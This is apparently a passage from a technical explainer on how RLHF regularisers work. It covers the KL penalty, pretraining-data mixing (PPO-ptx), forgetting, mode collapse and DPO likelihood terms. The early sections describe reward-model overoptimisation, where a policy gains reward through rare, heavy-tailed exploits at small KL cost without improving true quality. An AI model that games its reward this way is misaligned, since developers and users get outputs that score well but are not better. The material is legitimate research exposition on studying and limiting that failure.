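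The rise and fall also appears in methods that have no separate reward model, so it is still necessary to watch for a peak when using them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, though a quadratic curve in d did about as well.

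### When a small divergence hides a large failure

A policy can be over-optimised even if its KL divergence from the reference model is low. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that in this case some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model, yet are no better than the reference model in true value.

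The proof relies on how little KL charges for a rare event. Suppose the reference model gives some output with a probability of one in a billion. A new policy gives that output 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Then

KL(policy‖reference) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

The output has become ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is less than half that of moving a two-way choice from 50:50 to 90:10. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.003 reward points, so the change raises the training objective if the output scores just 0.3 points above average. If the output's reference probability were one in a trillion, the KL divergence would still be only 0.22 nats.

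How much the policy's average reward rises for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats depends on the tail of the reward distribution. Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above r is e⁻ʳ, which is a light tail. A one-in-a-billion output then scores about 21, and producing it 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 0.2. If the chance is instead r⁻³, a heavy tail, an equally rare output scores about 1,000, and producing it 1% of the time raises the average by about 10.

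The exploit requires even less divergence further along the heavy tail. An output that scores a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the policy gives it once in 100,000 responses, the average reward again rises by 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. No ordinary value of β would discourage this, and someone reading a few hundred responses would almost certainly miss it.

The penalty works much better when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed with no upper bound, then lowering β can raise true value without limit.

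They then tested which case describes real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from the chat version of Llama 7B with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores were roughly normal, which means light tails. On random text, a smaller reward model's scores also looked light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 (a one-in-a-billion chance is about −21). Giving that sequence 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

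These reward models therefore don't seem to allow the low-KL exploit in the theorem. But the reassuring theorem holds only if errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

Part of the explanation may be that training can't reward outputs it never samples, and a run the size of InstructGPT's would almost never sample a given one-in-a-billion output. A policy could still reach such an output in stages, if moderately odd outputs score well and reinforcing them makes odder ones more likely.

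A bounded reward prevents this problem. If a checker scores each response from 0 to 1, changing 1% of the responses can add at most 0.01 to the average. An adaptive controller that holds KL at a target does not prevent it. Kwa and colleagues argue that when the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can stay at the target and keep gaining reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. They expect true quality to end up near that of the reference model.

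### Drift on prompts outside the training set

OpenAI tried to remove InstructGPT's alignment tax by raising the KL coefficient β as high as 2.0, 100 times the usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP, two reading-comprehension benchmarks, never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. Measuring drift from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results. Mixing pretraining text into the updates restored both scores with only a small loss of reward.

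The likely reason is that training measures the divergence only on its own prompts. Written out in full, the penalty is

β · (average over training prompts x of KL(policy's responses to x ‖ reference's responses to x)).

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, and presumably few were passages followed by benchmark questions. A prompt that never appears in training has no weight in this average, so the policy's responses to it can change completely without increasing the penalty. The penalty limits such changes only indirectly, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt. Raising β shrinks every change, including those that would increase the reward, which would explain the fall in reward.

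OpenAI did not test this explanation, but the result with GPT-3 as the reference supports it. GPT-3 still had the lost reading skills, so switching to it should have helped if the problem had been using the SFT model as the reference. The switch didn't help, which is consistent with the KL penalty being applied on the wrong prompts.

### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

Drift on the training prompts might still be a useful warning sign if a policy that changes a lot on those prompts also tends to change elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that it does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they did dozens of runs with different settings, some with SFT and others with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure,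 with no KL penalty.

For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering skills such as coding and general knowledge. The GRPO runs improved on the new task and lost almost nothing on the old ones. The SFT runs reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out what predicts capability loss, Shenfeld and colleagues built a test case small enough to train to completion many times. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. A quadratic curve in KL(reference‖policy), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting. KL(policy‖reference), the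 direction that RLHF penalizes, explained 93%, and measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%.

The figure of 0.96 applies only to this small network. For the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. This is plausible, but there could be other causes.

Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning drifts so little. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and makes whatever succeeds more likely. If it only removes the wrong answer, the correct ones rise to 75% and 25%, and KL(policy‖reference) is 0.92 nats, the minimum for a policy that is always right. SFT on a dataset that contains only the rarer correct answer would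 produce an equally accurate policy, but one 2.30 nats from the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy closest to the reference.

A comparison of four training methods on the chemistry questions supports the explanation. Two methods trained the model on its own responses and two on fixed data, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers. The model drifted less and forgot less with both methods that used its own responses. Including wrong answers made little difference.

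### Training without the penalty

In most tests, removing the KL penalty did not increase forgetting, although we would expect it to if drift predicts forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, once with the penalty (β = 0.05) and once without it (β = 0). Gains on the new task and losses elsewhere were similar in both cases, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

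In a harder test, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on seven tasks one after another (*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*). Final accuracy across the tasks averaged 60.0% with the KL penalty (β = 0.01), 59.5% without it and 54.0% with SFT.

Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't the main reason why reinforcement learning preserves what a model has learned. Their own results limit that conclusion. Without the penalty, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from the end of the previous task. The 59.5% therefore describes the attempts that worked. The penalty also made a visible difference on general benchmarks that none of the seven tasks covered:

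| Benchmark, with step-by-step reasoning | Before training | GRPO with the penalty | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE (describing only objects that are present) | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |

The 12.4-point drop on POPE means that the model trained without the penalty was wrong more often about which objects were in a picture, but only when it reasoned before answering. When it answered directly, it scored 87.6, higher than the model trained with the penalty, so a test that used only direct answers would have shown an improvement.

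### Reconciling the results

The findings are consistent if training on the model's own responses keeps drift low by itself, because removing the explicit penalty would then change little. The runs by Shenfeld and colleagues support this directly, since they had no penalty and the models still drifted less than with SFT.

*Retaining by Doing* gives weaker support. For two small models, it measured KL(reference‖policy) on the new task and the average accuracy loss on other tasks. Each cell below gives the divergence, then the loss in percentage points. "Self-SFT" means supervised training on correct responses the model wrote before training began.

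| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on a larger model's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
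| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every row. However, these GRPO runs included the KL penalty, so we can't tell from them whether sampling alone would have kept the divergence low. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence had the smaller loss in four of the six rows. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and loss was 0.52.

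KL values also don't carry over between tasks. Llama lost nothing after a KL drift of 70.6 on the puzzles, while Qwen lost 14 points after a drift of 3.0 on general knowledge. A team can use KL to compare runs on the same task, but a KL limit taken from another task would be close to meaningless.

Self-SFT trains a model on correct responses sampled from its starting version. In principle, these responses represent the closest successful policy that Shenfeld and colleagues describe, yet training on them still caused large drift. This is likely because the model trained repeatedly on at most five responses per prompt, which pulled it towards those particular texts. When the researchers sampled new responses from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing.

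A model can still forget when it is trained on samples from its own policy. InstructGPT was trained with PPO on its own responses and still lost reading skills. Lin and colleagues also drew new responses in every round when they fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, and its translation kept getting worse. In the study by Lai and colleagues, training with a reinforcement learning method called ReMax lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 47.5 to 35.4, even with the KL penalty.

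The type of reward may explain part of the difference. With a pass-or-fail checker, the reward can't rise any further once the policy always succeeds. The closest policy that always succeeds is 0.92 nats from a reference model that succeeds 40% of the time, and 4.6 nats from one that succeeds 1% of the time. A learned reward model always scores some responses higher than others, so the policy can keep drifting for as long as training lasts. The experiments that found little forgetting without a penalty all used checkable answers and fairly small models, so they don't show that a team training against a reward model can safely leave the penalty out.

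### Why answers become alike despite the penalty

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a finding by Kirk and colleagues that models give less varied answers after RLHF than after SFT. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, but theorists disagree about whether the penalty can prevent this loss of variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty gives some probability to every response the reference model might give, so it can't collapse onto a single one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. A paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, cited in *What Is Lost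 in Post-Training?* (2026), makes the stronger claim in its title that KL-regularised reinforcement learning "Is Designed to Mode Collapse".

The guarantee of a non-zero probability is correct but offers little protection in practice. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, perhaps for no good reason. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives the lower-scoring answer 0.7% of the time, so someone who asked the question ten times would have about a 6% chance of seeing it. Keeping that answer at 25% would require a β of about 0.09, which would also limit every improvement the team wants.

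The penalty can slow the loss of variety during reinforcement learning but can't restore variety that an earlier stage removed. If SFT has already made one of two equally rewarded answers nine times as common as the other, the optimal policy keeps that ratio.

Changing the reward addresses the cause more directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of reaching it, so that common outcomes receive less. This aims to make the policy's probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would have probabilities of two thirds and one third. The KL penalty would then only need to keep the policy near its reference. Another option is to replace KL with a different measure of divergence. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from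 Human Feedback*, this can increase variety but somewhat reduce alignment.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a policy gives up a behaviour completely. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies models that lose points for wrong answers and can decline to answer. Suppose a model starts out declining 10% of questions and loses an average of 0.5 points per question because of wrong answers. A policy that always declines scores zero, and its KL(policy‖reference) is only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so at any β below about 0.22 it still outscores the starting model after the penalty. KL(reference‖policy) would be infinite for the same policy.

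The KL penalty discourages collapse more strongly when collapsing requires the model to change a long text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own responses. The model can earn that reward by always giving the same answer. If it has to distort its reasoning to do this, the penalty grows with the length of the reasoning. Changing 200 tokens at 0.5 nats each adds 100 nats to the KL divergence, while changing a one-token answer at the same rate adds 0.5. The paper's method therefore removes both the reward signal and the penalty from the answer, so the model can improve its score only by changing its reasoning.

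### Why control has moved to the sampling policy

The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when a checker supplies the reward. Rewards are then bounded, the policy has a natural stopping point, and a model that learns to reason at length has to write text that its reference model rarely wrote. The penalty discourages this useful change as well as harmful ones. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, the two recipes that Lambert lists as having no KL penalty, use this newer style of training.

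Developers still need to limit a different kind of drift, the distance between the policy they are updating and the policy that generated the responses. Reinforcement learning uses those responses to estimate which tokens to make more or less likely. Once the policy has moved too far from that earlier version, the estimates no longer describe its behaviour, and further updates can make it worse even when the reward is perfect.

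*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how much this limit can matter. In its small-scale experiments, GRPO updated the policy several times on each batch of responses, with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) towards the policy that had generated the batch. When the researchers removed the penalty on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, the error rate rose during training instead of falling. These models trained from scratch without a reference model, so the benefit came entirely from staying close to the policy that had generated the data.

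Large training systems make the mismatch harder to avoid. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) train models to carry out command-line tasks. Some of their machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses often come from a slightly older version of the policy. The two sets of machines also run different software, which can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Ivison and colleagues keep the model's final layer at higher numerical precision to reduce this mismatch.

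They also use an algorithm called DPPO, which leaves a token out of the update when the difference between its two probabilities is too large. A token that goes from 0.90 to 0.60 has changed by 0.30, while one that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by only 0.002. A rule based on ratios would treat the second change as larger because the probability tripled.

Some of Ivison and colleagues' runs still collapsed late in training, depending on the dataset. They tested each run every 100 steps and reported the version that scored best on one of their benchmarks. This is a form of early stopping, and it has part of the effect that Gao and colleagues found the KL penalty to have.

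Keeping each update close to the sampling policy doesn't limit how far the policy moves over the whole run. KL grows roughly with the square of distance, so 500 steps of 0.0001 nats each could take the policy 25 nats from its starting point if they all went in the same direction. That may be harmless or even necessary when a checker provides the reward, but with a learned reward model it can take the policy well past its peak in quality, even though each update looks safe.

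A team that trains against a reward model therefore still has good reason to keep a small KL penalty towards the SFT model. If the team drops the penalty, it should still keep the SFT model and regularly measure how far the trained model has diverged from it, using prompts from both inside and outside the training set.

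## Mixing pretraining data into the RL updates

After a larger β failed to restore InstructGPT's reading scores, OpenAI trained the policy on GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues call this method PPO-ptx and used it for the main InstructGPT models. It recovered most of the performance lost during PPO on several benchmarks. It also doubled the training time and made the models less truthful on TruthfulQA.

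### The objective and one training step

PPO-ptx adds one term to the usual RLHF objective. Training maximises

E[r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y))] + γ · E[ln π(t)].

As before, π is the policy, ρ is the reference model and y is the policy's response to a customer's prompt. The new symbol t stands for a passage of pretraining text, so ln π(t) measures how well the policy predicts that passage. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary PPO.

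The γ term also amounts to a KL divergence. Maximising the average log-probability of text from a dataset is the same as minimising KL(dataset‖policy), because the two objectives differ only by a constant. PPO-ptx therefore penalises KL divergence in both directions, but on different text. The KL penalty acts on the policy's own responses to customers, while the pretraining term acts on internet text and becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something in that text.

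With OpenAI's settings, one round of training goes like this:

1. The policy responds to 512 customer prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and the code subtracts the KL penalty, with β at 0.02.
2. The code splits the 512 responses at random into eight minibatches of 64.
3. For one minibatch, the code computes the PPO gradient, the change in the weights that would make high-scoring responses more likely.
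4. The code draws eight pretraining passages for each response, or 512 in all, and computes the gradient that would make these passages more likely. It multiplies this gradient by γ, which is 27.8.
5. The code adds the two gradients together and updates the weights once, then moves on to the next minibatch.

A full run used 256,000 responses, which works out at about 4,000 updates and two million passages.

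The pretraining gradient is largest where the policy predicts worst, so text that the policy has become bad at predicting gets the strongest correction. If the policy gives the actual next token a probability of 0.95, the gradient on that token's score is 0.05. If the probability has fallen to 0.10, the gradient is 0.90. But text that no model could predict, such as a stranger's phone number, also produces large gradients, and these cancel out only when averaged over many passages.

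The values of γ (27.8) and β (0.02) can't be compared directly because the two coefficients multiply different quantities. Another team can't simply copy 27.8, because the right γ depends on the scale of the rewards, as the right β does, and on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a passage.

OpenAI also used pretraining text one stage earlier, when it trained the SFT model that PPO started from. It trained that model for two epochs on the contractors' responses, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues compared mixes of 0%, 10% and 50%. Only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings, and the models after PPO didn't seem very sensitive to the choice.

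### How much of the loss came back

The table below gives scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, using few-shot prompts, which included some solved examples. The last column is the number of points PPO-ptx gained over PPO divided by the number PPO had lost.

| Benchmark, few-shot | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
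| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% |

PPO-ptx restored the SQuADv2 score to GPT-3's level and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The human ratings hardly changed, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the PPO models on prompts written for GPT-3. Both versions started from SFT models trained with the 10% mix, so pretraining text in the SFT stage was not enough to prevent the losses in the PPO column.

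Recovery was less complete when the prompt gave only an instruction (zero-shot). The next table adds OpenAI's SFT baseline.

| Benchmark, zero-shot | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French-to-English translation | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
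| HellaSwag | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 | 168% |

On zero-shot DROP, PPO-ptx recovered only 15% of the loss. But reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the fall from 27.53, because the SFT baseline already scored only 15.79. PPO scored 2.71 points below that baseline, and PPO-ptx regained 2.15 of those points. The baseline is an imperfect guide to where PPO started, because it was trained on the contractors' responses for 16 epochs, while PPO's starting model was trained for two. The baseline may therefore have lost more performance than the starting model.

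The contrast between zero-shot and few-shot results is sharper in the smaller models. Adding pretraining data barely changed the 1.3-billion-parameter model's zero-shot scores, which went from 45.37 to 45.46 on SQuADv2 and from 14.70 to 14.71 on DROP. In the 6-billion-parameter model, both zero-shot scores fell, with DROP going from 12.34 to 10.64. But on few-shot SQuADv2, each model gained more than 10 points and ended close to GPT-3.

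A likely explanation is that a few-shot prompt looks like a document with a repeating pattern, and pretraining gives a model much more practice in continuing such patterns than in following an instruction given without examples.

Some of the zero-shot loss could also be a change of style, because DROP and SQuADv2 measure how closely the words of a response match a short target answer. For a DROP question about which age group had the second most people, the target is "25 to 44", and a model that puts the right answer in a full sentence gets less than half marks. SFT and PPO both teach a model to write for customers, who often want sentences, whereas solved examples in the prompt show it that a few words are enough.

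These 2022 results are for GPT-3, which scored no higher than 36 on DROP in these tests. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 93.5 for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The scoring may differ, but the gap is too wide to assume that the recovery shares in the tables hold for a current model.

### Choosing γ, the amount of text and the length of the run

OpenAI chose γ with a sweep on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, though the effect of γ differed between tasks. Higher values also lowered the reward, so the benchmarks set a lower limit on γ, and the amount of reward the team will give up sets an upper limit. Human ratings barely changed with γ, so the team could not have used them to choose it. A value of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes.

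Ouyang and colleagues tuned γ on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recovery on those two benchmarks partly reflects the tuning. Translation and HellaSwag are fairer tests of whether pretraining data protects skills that nobody was monitoring. The 76% recovery in few-shot translation is probably the most informative figure for a team that can't test every skill.

Using more pretraining passages per response makes their average gradient less noisy without changing its weight, which γ sets. With four passages per response, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text during training, even though γ was unchanged. In early tests, 32 passages gave better human ratings but made training take several times as long. OpenAI settled on eight, which made training take twice as long as it did without pretraining data. If the passages are independent, moving from four to eight cuts the noise by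 about 29%, and moving from eight to 32 halves it.

Longer training brought the losses back. OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. The model was better than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 early in training but slightly worse on both by the end. At these settings, pretraining data slowed the capability loss but did not stop it. OpenAI also found no benefit from training a model of this size beyond 256,000 responses. A team that lengthens a run for other reasons should repeat its capability tests near the end, even if its γ passed an earlier sweep.

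Pretraining data also seemed to make training more stable. For the two smaller models, every run without it at a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ broke down, while runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate.

### The cost in truthfulness

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. In their full results, which cover three model sizes with three kinds of prompt, adding pretraining data to PPO lowered the share of true answers in all nine cases.

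In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count an answer as true if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore score 100% on truthfulness, so they also measure how often an answer is both true and informative.

The table gives both measures for the 175-billion-parameter models, as percentages. "Question format" means the prompt begins with six trivia questions and their answers. "Instruction" means the prompt tells the model to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

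| Prompt | True: GPT-3 | True: PPO | True: PPO-ptx | True and informative: GPT-3 | True and informative: PPO | True and informative: PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question format | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction | 57.0 | 87.9 | 81.5 | 22.6 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 94.4 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

With both parts of the prompt, the share of true answers dropped from 94.4% for PPO to 61.0% for PPO-ptx, and false answers rose from 5.6% to 39.0%. PPO declined to answer somewhat more often, but this explains only about 6 of the 33 points, since 35.6% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with 29.5% for PPO-ptx. The remaining 27 points are true, informative answers that PPO-ptx no longer gave.

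With the instruction alone, however, PPO-ptx gave fewer true answers than PPO but many more that were both true and informative. Half of PPO's answers to this prompt were true but uninformative, so pretraining data made the model less evasive but also led it to make more false statements. The 6-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. In the other seven cases, both measures fell.

OpenAI used trained models, not people, to judge these answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that such a judge agreed with human verdicts 90–96% of the time. Judge error could explain a 4-point drop in the question format, but almost certainly not a 33-point drop.

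We can expect web text to have this effect because people repeat misconceptions online, and a model trained to predict what they write learns to repeat them too. Lin, Hilton and Evans call the results imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the training data. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest model's answer was only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. Larger models predict web text better, and in these tests the largest were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues suggested that training on goals other than imitating the web would improve truthfulness more than making models bigger, but the γ term brings that imitation back during RLHF.

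The scores may also mean that PPO-ptx follows instructions less closely when a prompt looks like a document. It would then treat the six trivia questions as a web page to continue and give the answer such a page would contain. Adding the instruction to the question format raised PPO's share of true answers from 75.5% to 94.4%, but lowered PPO-ptx's from 71.2% to 61.0%. In the two smaller models, the same addition raised PPO's share by 17 and 26 points and PPO-ptx's by only 2 or 3.

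Results on Winogender also suggest that mixing in pretraining data returns a model to GPT-3's behaviour. The benchmark uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, and OpenAI measured how undecided each model was between them, where 1 bit means completely undecided. Without any instruction, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 bits, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. The other two sizes followed the same pattern, with PPO-ptx within 0.01 bits of GPT-3. PPO had made the models more certain, and adding pretraining text reversed this almost exactly. The reversal is welcome if PPO's certainty had no basis, but returning to GPT-3's behaviour is harmful where GPT-3 repeats a myth.

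The two explanations call for different remedies. If the falsehoods come from the pretraining text, a team can filter it, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest doing to reduce toxic and biased output. If they come from the model's tendency to continue documents, text that includes instructions and good responses would help more than cleaner web pages.

### Replacing web text with selected examples

Few of the published recipes from 2025 and 2026 follow the InstructGPT method closely. Lambert groups pretraining gradients with other techniques that he thinks developers mostly add to stabilise one system and then remove in the next generation of models.

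Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, is an exception. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes an auxiliary "PTX loss" during reinforcement learning. The loss has the same form as InstructGPT's γ term, but Moonshot applied it to hand-selected, high-quality samples. Moonshot used it to keep the model from forgetting this data and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks.

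Moonshot says the addition substantially improved Kimi K2's performance across a wider range of domains. Its description omits the loss's weight, the ratio of samples to responses and any comparison with a run without the loss, so other teams can't reproduce the choice or judge the size of the benefit.

Kimi K2 also reverses the usual priority of the KL penalty over mixed-in data. Its reinforcement learning objective penalizes drift from the previous version of the policy, which generated the responses, but includes no penalty for drift from an SFT model. The selected samples therefore tied the model more directly to what it had learned before reinforcement learning.

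It is unclear whether Moonshot kept the method. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a new reinforcement learning objective with no PTX term, and its account of the algorithm doesn't mention dropping one. The missing term is weak evidence that Moonshot stopped using the PTX loss, because the formula for Kimi K2 also omits it and only the text below that formula mentions it.

Teams that build on someone else's model often have to replace the pretraining text because they don't have it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) follows the InstructGPT recipe but computes the PTX term on its SFT dataset for this reason. The term then gives the policy practice in whatever the SFT examples cover, so translation benefits only if some of those examples are translations. It also can't restore skills that the model had already lost during SFT.

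A model can also generate its own replay text, which avoids storing old examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds a weighted replay loss to ordinary training on new text, and finds that samples from the model itself can replace real pretraining data. The experiments used next-token prediction with a small learning rate of 10⁻⁵, not reinforcement learning. Forgetting also depended on model size, the amount of data and the learning rates in both stages of training, so self-generated text isn't a complete remedy. It would presumably also carry over the model's existing misconceptions.

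### Other ways to bring in old examples

PPO-ptx adds the reward gradient and the text gradient in every update. *ZeroHero* (2026) instead alternates between the two kinds of training, for small language models that act in an environment. The environment rewards the results of an action but gives no direct guidance on the accompanying language, so the language can deteriorate while the actions improve. At scheduled intervals, the method pauses PPO and trains the model on a teacher's responses.

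The supervised phases could overwrite what the model has just learned from PPO about choosing actions. To limit this, the method freezes a copy of the current policy at the start of each supervised phase and keeps the model's action predictions close to that copy's. During PPO, it also penalizes KL(reference‖policy) on the language tokens, with the SFT model as the reference. The usual RLHF penalty uses the opposite direction, so this one penalizes the policy more heavily when it assigns low probability to language that the SFT model considers likely.

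Old examples can also be mixed into the responses used for reinforcement learning. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical model, where old and new behaviour are two bell curves and training sets the weight of each. If SFT uses only new data, the best weight for the old behaviour is zero, even though the model could represent both. If 10% of the data is old, it is exactly 10%.

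Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can have a target that already includes the old behaviour, but it learns only from samples, and a policy that has almost lost the old behaviour rarely produces examples of it. The proposed fix mixes a small share of real old examples into each batch and reweights the responses to correct for the mixture. The reweighting keeps the gradient correct on average, so the objective doesn't change. Each batch is also very likely to contain old examples; with a 5% share, a batch of 512 would have about 26. The γ term, by contrast, adds a new objective that competes with the reward.

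These percentages don't apply directly to a language model, because the simplified model makes old and new behaviour compete for one fixed total. A real model can respond differently to different prompts, translating when asked to translate and chatting when asked to chat, so 10% of old data doesn't limit it to 10% of its old skill.

### Likelihood terms on the model's own answers

Some recent recipes raise the probability of text that the policy has just written. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, computes an ordinary language-modelling loss on the correct responses in each batch and adds it to the reinforcement learning loss with a weight α. This makes fuller use of correct responses. The paper also suggests that the extra loss makes the policy less likely to exploit the reward and keeps its output reasonable.

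This resembles PPO-ptx in form, but it doesn't protect the same abilities, because the responses all answer the current training prompts. A model that trains only on mathematics, for example, gets no practice in translation. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) similarly says that methods that add verified responses to stabilise training don't guarantee that a model will maintain its performance outside the target domains. It treats PPO-ptx as an early example of training that combines several learning signals.

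The source of the text also affects how far a likelihood term moves the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training could match reinforcement learning's balance between new accuracy and forgetting when the training data came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The harm therefore came from the distribution of responses being taught rather than from the supervised loss itself. A likelihood term should cause little drift when applied to the policy's own correct answers, but could cause a lot when applied to a different model's polished answers.

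### A likelihood term beside DPO

DPO's loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. Training can widen this gap while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Adding a likelihood term to the loss can help correct this.

In this example, two responses each start with a log-probability of −20, the preferred one is 20 tokens long, and DPO's β is 0.1. The table shows two possible outcomes of training. Its last column adds, with a weight of 1, the preferred response's average negative log-probability per token.

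| | Log-probability of preferred response | Log-probability of rejected response | DPO loss | DPO loss plus likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −20 | 0.693 | 1.693 |
| Outcome A | −15 | −30 | 0.201 | 0.951 |
| Outcome B | −25 | −40 | 0.201 | 1.451 |

The DPO loss alone is the same for both outcomes, even though in outcome B the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely than before training, and the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared. Adding the likelihood term makes the loss clearly lower for outcome A. Training could still end in outcome B, because its combined loss is also lower than at the start, so the weight matters here as well.

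Lambert gives the general formula as the DPO loss plus α times the negative log-likelihood and credits it to Pang and colleagues (2024). He lists it as scaffolding alongside InstructGPT's pretraining gradients.

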